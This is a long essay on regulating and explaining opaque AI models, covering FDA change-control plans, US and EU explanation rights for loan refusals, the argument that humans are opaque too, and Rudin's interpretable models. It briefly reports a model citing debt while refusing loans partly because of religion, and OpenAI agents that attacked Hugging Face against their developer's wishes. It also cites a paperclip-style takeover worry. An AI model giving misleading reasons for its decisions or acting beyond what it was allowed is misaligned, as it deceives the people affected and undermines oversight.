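The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has longer experience of overseeing the release and monitoring of software. Software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which the manufacturer generally needs FDA authorisation to sell. A significant change normally requires a new application. This requirement suits a pacemaker better than a model that its developer wants to retrain twice a year, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

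A company that sells software for flagging possible strokes on brain scans might expect to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners.

1. In its original application, the company describes the specific changes it intends to make. It might say that it will retrain the model on images from new scanners, but will not extend it to children or to other diseases.
2. It writes a protocol for making each change: where the new data will come from, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will deliver the update and inform users.
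3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and authorises both.
5. When the company later makes a change, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company can release it without a new application, and keeps the records. If the version fails, the company cannot release it under the plan. Any change that the plan does not cover goes back through the ordinary process.

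The tests in the protocol do most of the work. Imagine that the new version must find at least 90% of strokes, and that the lower end of a 95% confidence interval has to clear that mark. The company tests it on 300 scans of patients who had a stroke. For a measured detection rate p on n scans, the lower end is roughly

p − 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

In an invented example, if the model finds 285 of the 300, p is 0.95 and the lower end is about 0.925, so the version passes. If it finds 276, p is 0.92, which looks good enough, but the version fails because the lower end is about 0.889. The FDA and the company agree on the standard before either knows the result, which makes it harder to explain away a disappointing test when a launch is due. The self-imposed commitments by AI developers described in the previous section are all less binding.

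The plan does not require the company to know why the model flagged a particular scan. It works because the task is narrow and its answers can be checked, since doctors eventually learn whether the patient had a stroke. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and no single score could measure its performance on all of them. The loan model falls somewhere in between, because the bank finds out which borrowers default but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

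Monitoring is the weaker half of the American system. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to an FDA database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports on about 950 AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the system is not sufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. Malfunction reports work well for visible failures, such as a cracked valve. But a stroke detector may gradually miss more cases because a hospital's patients have changed, without ever failing in a way that someone reports. The devices in the study are mostly older and narrower than today's language models, so the finding is more about the reporting system than about current AI. Still, the medical device field has a legal duty to report and decades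 of practice, and its reports did not show regulators how well the products were working.

### Voluntary access and state laws in the United States

For general-purpose models, the American federal government relies on requests. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models, and expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. The order is mainly about cybersecurity and followed the arrival of models that can find many software vulnerabilities, which defenders want to repair before attackers can use them.

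SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that officials were to develop a classified benchmark to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", and that the government would then ask the developer of such a model for access for up to 30 days, under rules protecting confidentiality and intellectual property. The order formalized an existing practice, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, had announced similar agreements with several developers in May, as EY notes. The government learns from this access what a model can do in one dangerous field, but not why the model would refuse someone a loan.

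A voluntary scheme can also put pressure on a company without giving it clear rules. Later in June, before the new framework existed, OpenAI limited initial access to GPT-5.6 to government-cleared customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, complained that the country now had an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules". This criticism is valid for testing as well as fairness, because if the benchmark is classified and nobody publishes the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a cleared model passed a demanding test or an easy one.

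The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds an external auditor, and also covers internal controls and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the president and leading technology companies had signed it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could establish whether a company ran the tests it claims to have run, and whether anyone overruled the results.

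California and New York require developers of frontier models to disclose safety information, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. It also notes a draft federal bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, though they need not hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties but gives developers less time to report incidents. Under either law, a developer may release a model it cannot explain, as long as it publishes how it assessed the risks and does not misstate what it found.

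### When one person can demand reasons

Requirements to document and monitor a model do little for an applicant. Even a model that meets them can reject her without giving a reason, so other laws matter more to her.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, according to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to in such cases. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment*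 (CJEU, 2025).

The company has to describe the "procedure and principles" in a way that lets the person see which of her data it used (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). If it believes that this would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the matter to an authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Handing over the algorithm doesn't satisfy the law either, because the court reasoned that a complex formula would not be an intelligible explanation (CJEU, 2025). The same presumably applies to a list of a model's billions of weights.

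The judgment also suggests that, for a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A bank with an opaque model can find this out by running the model again with changed data, without looking inside it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the applicant's debt repayments take 45% of her income. Because a language model's answers can vary from one run to the next, the bank submits her application 20 times at that ratio and 20 times at each of several lower ones. If the model advises refusal 19 times at 45%, 14 times at 40% and 3 times at 35%, the bank can tell her that a ratio of 35% would probably have changed the advice.

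Such an answer is accurate, and the applicant can act on it, but it covers only the factors that someone chose to vary. If religion had changed the decision, as in the example from Arcuschin and colleagues, a bank that varied only income and debt would tell her accurately about her debts but leave out religion.

The GDPR right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, and in the loan example an officer has the last word. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU court interpreted this condition broadly in its earlier *SCHUFA* ruling (2023), holding that a credit score already counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The applicant could therefore probably invoke the GDPR if the officers follow the model almost every time, but she would need another basis if they often depart from it.

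The AI Act was meant to give people a right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated. The corresponding *Recital 171*, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output.

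This is a right to an explanation of the decision, and only indirectly of the model. The bank could answer that the model advised refusal, that an officer reviewed the file, and that the applicant's level of debt was decisive. The bank can give that answer without inspecting the model's activations, but the answer has to be true. If the officer took the point about debt from the model's written reasoning, the bank cannot be sure that debt was why the model advised refusal, and the applicant may pay down a loan that was not the reason for it.

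The right also has gaps. AlgoSoc warns that companies can avoid owing an explanation under Article 86 by arguing that their system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task for a human assessment. A bank that made this argument about its model's advice would probably fail, because the Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people, and assessing creditworthiness is a standard case of profiling. Timing is a bigger obstacle. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the Omnibus did not postpone it, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. A court could hold that the right already exists, or that it has no effect until then. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a set of proposals from the European consumer organisation, calls for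 guidelines that would have deployers offer explanations proactively and let people file a complaint if they don't receive a proper one.

### Notices of refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long required American lenders to give a statement of reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as quoted in WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score does not meet this requirement, and saying only that a model recommended refusal would probably not meet it either.

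The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, addressed opaque models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when a complex algorithm prevents them from accurately identifying those reasons. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) added that lenders may not pick reasons from the agency's sample checklist if these do not accurately reflect the cause of the refusal. Together, the circulars came close to forbidding lenders from using a model unless they can identify the reasons for its refusals.

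In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the first of these circulars, along with many other guidance documents on the same law, as the law firm Steptoe notes. Withdrawing guidance does not amend a statute or a regulation, so lenders still owe specific reasons. But the agency no longer has a public statement in force that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to give them. A lender that argued in court that complexity is an excuse would now have a slightly better chance, though the law contains no exception for complex models.

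An older credit scorecard adds up points for each factor, so a lender can find the reasons for a denial by arithmetic. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for credit history, 20 for level of debt and 25 for income, a total of 55. Applicants who barely pass score an average of 35, 40 and 27 on the same factors, a total of 102. Her shortfall of 47 points divides exactly into 25 for history, 20 for debt and 2 for income. The lender names history and debt as the principal reasons, and the official commentary on Regulation B permits this kind of comparison.

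A language model may treat a short credit history as serious for one applicant and trivial for another, depending on the rest of the file, rather than adding up points for each factor. There is therefore no single correct way to divide a refusal among its causes. Barez and colleagues noted that methods for estimating such a division can give different results for the same prediction. If one method ranks debt first and another ranks employment first, the bank has two possible notices and cannot tell which is accurate. It could still comply if both methods and a set of repeated runs all identified the same factor, but they often won't for borderline applicants, who would benefit most from a correct reason.

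More simply, the bank can let a readable scorecard make the decision and use the language model only to collect and check documents. The reasons then come from the scorecard and are exact, but the bank loses any extra accuracy the model's judgement offered. The arrangement works only if the officers never see the model's opinion of the applicant, since it may influence them without appearing in the notice.

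## The argument that people are opaque too

A bank that doesn't let its language model make lending decisions will usually leave them to a scorecard or a loan officer. The officer can state her reasons for refusing a loan, but nobody can inspect the process in her brain that led to the refusal, and few people think this disqualifies her. Some philosophers conclude that critics of opaque models hold machines to a standard they have never applied to people.

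### The double-standard argument

In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can explain its decisions fully and satisfactorily. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, objected that human decision-makers do not meet this standard either. Their argument has four steps:

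1. Human decisions rest on processes that nobody can inspect, including the person who decides.
2. We accept people as decision-makers anyway, as long as they can give ordinary reasons.
3. AI systems can be made at least as transparent as people in this sense.
4. If a degree of transparency is good enough for a person, it is good enough for a machine that makes the same decision.

Anyone who demands more of a machine merely because it is opaque is therefore applying a double standard.

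Zerilli and colleagues use "ordinary reasons" to mean the beliefs and aims that people cite when they explain themselves. Someone who stays in on a Saturday night may say that she is saving for a house, and nobody who asked would want a far longer list of the states of her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, and distinguishes it from explaining a thing by its design or its physics. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of AI decisions at a similar level. A system might report which factors counted most against an applicant, or what she would have to change to get a different result. They support a legal right to an explanation, but disagree with people who think the best explanation must describe the machine's internal workings.

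Step 3 needed some argument in 2019, because many of the systems in question produced only a score. A language model can now give a fluent reason for any advice. That reason may be wrong, as when Claude Sonnet 4 refused loans partly because of religion but cited debt. Defenders of the argument can accept this if people misstate their reasons in much the same way.

### How well people know their own reasons

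The classic evidence that people can be wrong about why they made a choice comes from a series of small studies that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977. In one, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. The rightmost item also did best when 378 people judged four different nightgowns.

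In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, students almost never cited the pairs, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked directly, about a third thought the pairs had influenced them. But these reports did not match the size of the effect. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others up to 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced.

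These studies do not show how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected participants to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The position effect is also an average, so some of the shoppers who denied it may have been right that position did not affect their own choice, even if they were wrong to think that one pair was better. The effect may not always favour the right. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani note in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* that people are said to prefer either the middle or the right of a row of identical items.

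*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual reading of the stocking study, arguing that those who cite it against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper might, for example, know that the last pair felt softest to her without knowing why. If so, she can reliably report her impression but not its cause. On this view people still have a good deal of self-knowledge, but that doesn't help a refused applicant much, because she wants to know why she was refused.

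Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues later showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Then, by sleight of hand, they gave each person the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had not made, which the researchers called choice blindness. Experimenters have since found something similar with political opinions by telling people they had positively rated the opposite of the policy they had actually supported. Many accepted this and defended the supposed view, and the change in attitude could persist a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

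Choice blindness shows that people can convincingly explain a choice they didn't make. It is weaker evidence about how accurately they explain choices they did make, because the participants never gave reasons for their original choice, so there is nothing to compare the invented reasons with. An officer who refuses someone on a first impression may well be as unreliable about her reasons as these participants were. There is less reason to doubt the explanation of an officer who works through a checklist and writes down each figure before she decides.

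So step 1 holds for many human decisions, though probably not to the same degree for all of them.

### Why judges seem easier to understand

If people are this opaque, it is odd that we worry about it so little. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), propose that we overestimate how well we understand other people's decisions. They ran three online experiments with about 400 participants each. Some participants read about a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter watching video interviews, or a radiologist examining scans. Others read about an algorithm doing one of these jobs. Half of all participants immediately rated their understanding of the process on a scale from 1 to 7. The other half had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating.

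| Task | Person, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Before trying to explain anything, participants thought they understood the human much better. Trying to explain lowered their confidence in both cases, but more for the human, so most of the difference disappeared.

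A further experiment with 400 people suggests that the illusion arises because people draw on their understanding of themselves when they think about a judge, and do so less when they think about an algorithm. The researchers told some participants that predicting reoffending is easy and others that it is very hard, which changed how well they thought they would understand their own judgement. After participants tried to explain the judge's decisions, their ratings of how well they understood the judge fell by 1.38 points among those told it was easy and by 0.48 among those told it was very hard. For the algorithm, the falls were 0.72 and 0.91, which did not differ significantly.

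The experiments reproduced the basic result in new samples, but the same team ran them all, and the online participants knew nothing about how the particular decision-maker worked. A judge's colleagues might understand her decisions rather well. The ratings measured participants' feeling of understanding, so they don't show that judges and algorithms are equally opaque.

Step 2 of the argument also needs a qualification. In the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi and colleagues report three experiments, each with about 200 people, on how much explanation a decision-maker should have to give. Participants held algorithms to a higher standard each time, but they also expected a lot of explanation from humans. The average rating was 5.17 out of 7 for a judge, against 5.79 for an algorithm, and 5.43 for a radiologist, against 5.77. The gap was largest for recruiters, at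 4.73 against 5.66. Some participants might resolve the inconsistency by asking judges to explain more.

### Medicines that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex London made a related argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. London argued that they were entitled to do so because they had evidence that the drugs helped. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes this as a consistency argument that doctors should judge machine-learning models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

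London also thinks explanations can mislead. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because a plausible theory held that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Researchers usually have some account of why a drug ought to work, but about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use. He argues that choosing a more readable but less accurate model harms patients when it misses diseases that an opaque one would catch.

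This parallel is stronger than the comparison with human minds, because it gives a positive reason to trust something opaque. For the same reason, it requires more evidence from developers. A drug company has to show in controlled trials that a compound helps patients with a particular condition. In a comparable test of the loan model, the bank would randomly assign applications to officers who see the model's advice and officers who do not, and compare the results. It would also have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, to see whether they repaid. A limited preview in which nobody reports a problem is much weaker evidence than such trials.

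Lithium has also stayed the same for fifty years, whereas a language model is soon replaced, and a trial of the old model would be only indirect evidence about the new one. Doctors prescribe a drug for a short list of conditions, but people can ask a general-purpose model about anything.

An older medical example shows what testing on past records can miss. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network, the most accurate of several models at predicting deaths from pneumonia, rated patients with asthma at lower risk than others. These patients had died less often in the hospital records because doctors had usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the problem and correct it. A trial in which the model guided these decisions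 might also have revealed the danger, but only after exposing some patients to it.

### Whether algorithms owe a better explanation

The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh give two arguments for holding algorithms to a higher standard than people. The first begins with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. In Dennett's terms, the aircraft's automatic stability system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. But an investigator needs to know that the system relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that some decisions call for an explanation by design. Engineers can often give one for an algorithm, but nobody can give one for most human decisions. The second argument is that people decide how an algorithm works, so they bear more responsibility for what it does than for what another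 person does.

They are right that the purpose of an explanation matters. An applicant may be satisfied with "your debts are too high", while an engineer who has to prevent the next mistake will not be. But engineers designed the stability system and could find the fault. The developers of a language model never chose the rule that led to a particular refusal, and they cannot look it up. At most, then, the argument supports requiring the bank and its supplier to explain what people did decide: which data the bank sends to the model, what the developer rewarded in training, and what happens when part of an application is missing. They can do this without understanding the model's activations.

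The second argument turns Dennett's idea against Zerilli and colleagues. For Dennett, it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a system only if this helps us predict what it will do. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures partly by calculating

x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³

where each x is the colour value of one pixel. Nobody can translate this quantity into a belief about dogs. A simplified explanation might sound sensible, but nobody could check whether it matched what the network does. For such systems, they argue, ordinary reasons are unavailable and we have to fall back on explanations by design.

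People predict a good deal of a language model's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims, so it is not obviously a system of this kind. A bank can test whether the model's stated reasons are good predictors. Suppose the model's stated rule is to refuse applicants whose debt repayments exceed 40% of their income. The bank could submit 200 invented applications, half above the line and half below, with everything else unchanged. The stated rule would be a useful guide if the advice followed it in 190 cases, but little better than a coin toss if the advice followed it in 105. In the example from Arcuschin and colleagues, the stated reason failed a small test like this, because the same debt ratio ruled out one version of the applicant and not the other.

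The second argument is awkward when a model fails the test badly. If nobody can state the model's reasons or explain the refusal by the model's design, no developer can meet the higher standard. The bank would have to give up the model or rely on evidence about its behaviour. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat their standard as a default that can be overridden by other considerations, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque system. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would rather avoid the choice by using models that people can interpret from the start.

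### Familiar and unfamiliar failures

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill disputes only the fourth step. He argues that even if a person and a machine are equally transparent, what they conceal may differ. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, vary little between people, and are relatively safe, whereas those of AI systems change quickly and vary with the data and goals developers give them.

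His extreme case comes from writers who fear that a powerful AI system could carry out its instructions in a disastrous way, such as by turning the universe into paper clips. Nothing hidden in a human mind would lead to that decision, so the AI's ability to explain itself as plausibly as a person does not reassure these writers. His more ordinary case is discrimination. A prejudiced officer will tend to discriminate in familiar ways, while a model may do so in new ways that are better hidden.

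Hill denies that this is a double standard. He argues that if new kinds of human appeared as quickly as new AI systems and varied as much, we should not entrust decisions to them either. He would judge any class of decision-makers by how stable, uniform and safe its hidden processes are.

Hill offers no measurements, but the Bank of England experiment supports his point about uniformity, since three models of the same general kind responded differently when the researchers altered their activations. Calling human motives "safe" is too generous, given the history of war and persecution. But Hill's argument only requires them to be safer by comparison, and courts, audits and appeals have had a long time to adapt to human failings.

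Shared psychology also helps people predict one another. Bonezzi and colleagues found that people overrate their understanding of a judge partly because they look to how they themselves would reason. This is a poor way to learn how a judge reasons, but it can still help predict what she will do. An applicant can guess that a missed payment will count against her with a human loan officer and that an unusual turn of phrase probably won't. She has less reason to trust such guesses about a model.

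It is less clear that unfamiliar dangers call for more transparency in particular. Looking inside a model is one way to find out whether its hidden processes are safe. Another is a long trial in which it handles only small loans, which is roughly what a careful bank would do with a new officer whose background it could not check. Hill's argument gives developers a reason to provide more evidence about a new model than about a new employee, but some of that evidence could concern the model's behaviour.

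### Who answers for a refusal

An officer can lose her job for turning people down because of their religion, a penalty that can't be applied to a model. Some critics conclude that models should have to be more transparent to compensate. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people face penalties because their motives can lead them astray, and that machines have no such motives. This was more plausible for the scoring systems of 2019 than it is for recent agents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no career ambitions, but their developer still had to stop them from doing things it did not want them to do.

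Penalties also help the person who was harmed, who needs someone to correct the decision or pay for it. The law can require the bank to do this whether an officer or a model made the mistake. Opacity makes it harder to decide whether the bank or its supplier is at fault, since the bank will want to blame the supplier and neither may be able to show where the error arose. This is a better reason to settle liability in advance than to require a full account of every output.

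People are also bound by the reasons they give in a way that models are not. Some philosophers of mind hold that giving a reason is partly a promise to act on it, and call the effect mindshaping. If an officer tells an applicant that a short employment history was decisive and then approves someone with the same history, colleagues and applicants may complain, so the officer has reason to make later decisions consistent with that explanation. Follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments fit this view. When people saw the same pair of faces again, they tended to choose the one they had defended, even though they had originally rejected it.

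In that example, the effect helps later applicants but does little for the one already refused. It makes an officer's reason a better guide to her next decision without making it a more accurate account of the last one. A model's explanation in one session does not change its weights, so it does not help keep the model consistent in the next. A bank could partly make up for this with software that compares each refusal with earlier cases and sends back advice that contradicts them.

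### One error in every copy

When a bank replaces a hundred officers with one model, it may make no more mistakes on average, but the mistakes will come together. Suppose there are n officers who each decide m applications. Each officer has a probability q of some hidden flaw, and an officer with the flaw wrongly refuses a share f of applicants. The expected number of wrongful refusals is

n · m · q · f

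If a single model with the same chance of the same flaw handles all the applications, the expected number does not change. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result is likely to stray from that average, is

m · f · √(n · q(1 − q)) for officers whose flaws are independent

n · m · f · √(q(1 − q)) for copies of one model

Replacing n officers with one model multiplies the standard deviation of the number of wrongful refusals by √n, if the officers' flaws are independent and the model is as likely to be flawed as each officer. In an invented example, 100 officers decide 100 applications each, and each officer has a 5% chance of a flaw that leads to the wrongful refusal of one applicant in ten. The average is 50 wrongful refusals whether the officers or the model decide. With officers, the standard deviation is about 22, so the number will usually be somewhere near 50. It rises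 to about 218 with the model, because there is a 95% chance of no wrongful refusals and a 5% chance of 1,000.

Officers' flaws are not independent, since officers grow up in the same society and attend the same training courses. If the correlation between any two officers' flaws is ρ, the standard deviation for officers grows by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)ρ). A correlation of 0.1 raises it from 22 to about 72. The flaws in copies of a model are not perfectly correlated, because banks give the copies different instructions and data. Officers and copies therefore differ only in how strongly their flaws are correlated, though that difference can be large.

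It also affects whether the applicant can avoid the flaw by applying elsewhere. If a flawed officer refuses her, the next officer has a 14.5% chance of having the same flaw in this example. If a flawed model refuses her and the next bank uses the same model in the same way, she is certain to meet the same flaw again.

Zerilli and colleagues considered the objection that an algorithm can affect millions of people. They answered that some human decision-makers can too, since a national supreme court's rulings bind every citizen, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who decides. This is a fair answer, but it implies that a model advising thousands of loan officers should have to be more transparent than one loan officer. It should have to meet the standards we apply to a supreme court, which publishes its reasoning and usually has several judges hear a case.

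### Tests that only a machine allows

Models are easier to test than people in some ways. A bank can rerun a model on the same loan application, or change only one detail, whereas a loan officer would remember the application from the first reading. Researchers can send different officers applications that differ only in the applicant's name, but if one officer approves and the other refuses, they cannot tell whether the name or the officer made the difference, so they have to rely on averages over many pairs.

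Researchers with access to a model's weights can also alter its activations, which nobody can do to a loan officer. They can keep an exact copy of the model that refused an applicant last March, whereas a loan officer who refused her may judge differently after a year of other cases.

Copying a model spreads its errors, but it also makes testing more worthwhile, because tests of one copy are evidence about every copy that runs under the same conditions. Even ten thousand tests of one officer would reveal little about other officers. When the developer finds a flaw in the model, it can try to correct every copy at once, though it must then check that the correction has not introduced another flaw.

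These tests still miss any factor that nobody thought to vary, and they are an advantage only if someone runs them. If a bank could have tested a model with altered applications but didn't, it understands the model no better than it understands a loan officer.

A single standard of transparency can lead to heavier demands on machines than on people, because machines can be tested in ways that people can't. Zerilli and colleagues agree with their critics that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. A bank can run 200 altered loan applications through a model at very little cost, while examining a loan officer's brain would be intrusive and reveal almost nothing. A regulator could therefore require the tests for the model and accept the officer's written reasons without treating either unfairly.

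### From opacity to trust

The double-standard argument succeeds against a general ban on opaque decision-makers. Requiring a full account of the causes of every decision would exclude loan officers, and the same requirement for treatments would exclude lithium, whose mechanism is not fully understood. Keeping a particular model away from a particular decision requires a further reason, such as that the model fails in unfamiliar ways, that its errors would spread across many banks, or that an interpretable model would do the job as well.

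The argument does not show that any particular model deserves trust. A bank can't inspect a loan officer's reasoning either, so it checks her references, limits the loans she may approve at first and has someone review her files. Zerilli and colleagues similarly distinguish certifying a decision-maker in advance from auditing its performance. They want both for sensitive decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. They also think a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

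A developer who relies on the comparison with people therefore has to carry it out. For the loan model, that means measuring how often the bank's officers contradict themselves on similar files and how much their decisions change with an applicant's name, then running the same tests on the model. The model may well do better. Many other uses have no such figures, and some have no human equivalent. No loan officer handles ten million sessions a day, so the fact that people accept loan officers says little about how much evidence a service of that size should need.

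## The argument that understanding should come first

How much evidence such a service needs would matter less if people could understand the model behind it. Cynthia Rudin wants high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, to come from models simple enough to read. Nobody knows how to build a chatbot that way. People who worry about frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, therefore argue that developers should get better at understanding and monitoring them before making them much stronger. Some leaders of the companies that build these models now make the same argument.

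### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that people can follow it, for example by allowing it only a few factors. She contrasts this with a common practice in which a developer keeps an opaque model and builds a simpler one to imitate it. People then read the simpler model as an explanation of the opaque one.

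Rudin argues that an explanation that imitates a model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model in every case, a bank could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. It may be even less accurate for the people who most need it. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 of 10,000 loan applications. An imitation that approves everybody agrees with the model 90% of the time but explains none of the refusals.

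An imitation can also give the same answers as the original while using different factors. Many American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that relied partly on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation may use race where the original uses those two factors. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. In that case, a defendant told that he scored badly because he was black would be misinformed about the calculation, though he might still have a fair complaint about the result.

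Her alternative comes from an algorithm called CORELS, which searches data for a short list of if-then rules. For predicting rearrest, it produced three rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes. Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. An invented list for loans shows how such a model works:

1. If the applicant missed three or more payments last year, refuse.
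2. Otherwise, if debt repayments exceed 45% of income and the applicant has been in her job for less than a year, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if debt repayments exceed 60% of income, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

The bank goes down its list of rules and stops at the first one that fits. If that is the second rule, the applicant's debts and short employment are the whole reason for the refusal, and the bank can give that reason in its letter to her.

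Short lists also reduce clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With two entries, about 2% will. A judge can also see what a short list leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

She calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When the data come in a table with meaningful columns, she argues, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed set of data differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped more, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could then correct. In 2018 she had not yet come across a high-stakes application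 that required a completely opaque model.

Much of this evidence comes from her own projects, and she claims only that simple models are often as good as opaque ones. Where they are, neither argument from the previous section applies. A bank that chooses the more readable of two equally accurate models is not holding machines to a double standard, and nobody suffers from lost accuracy. Where the opaque model is clearly better, London's point about missed diseases still applies. A bank can find out whether the opaque model is better by testing both models on past borrowers.

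Banks and courts may still buy the opaque model, because few companies can make money selling a model that consists of three rules. Rudin considers this a major obstacle and thinks only policy can overcome it.

### Why this does not carry over to language models

A recidivism model makes a prediction from a row of facts about a person, while a language model has to continue free text on any subject. No short list of rules can answer a question about tax law or repair a computer program, so there is no human-readable alternative to compare with ChatGPT.

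The abilities that make language models useful also seem to come from the process that makes them opaque. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that AI developers mostly harness "a much simpler and less interpretable process" than ordinary software design. They pretrain a model to predict a vast amount of text, then use other techniques to draw out what it can do. Rudin thought designers could build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Somebody may manage the same for language, but her results on tabular data give little reason to expect it.

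Her warning about explanations does apply to the reasons a language model gives for refusing a loan and to the simplified diagrams researchers draw of its computation.

### Amodei's target for 2027

The argument that understanding frontier models should come first became prominent in April 2025 through Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He did not ask developers to stop, because he thought the forces behind AI were too powerful, but he thought people could still change the order in which they built things: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In a passage that Reece (2025) reproduces, he called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He wanted something like a very accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

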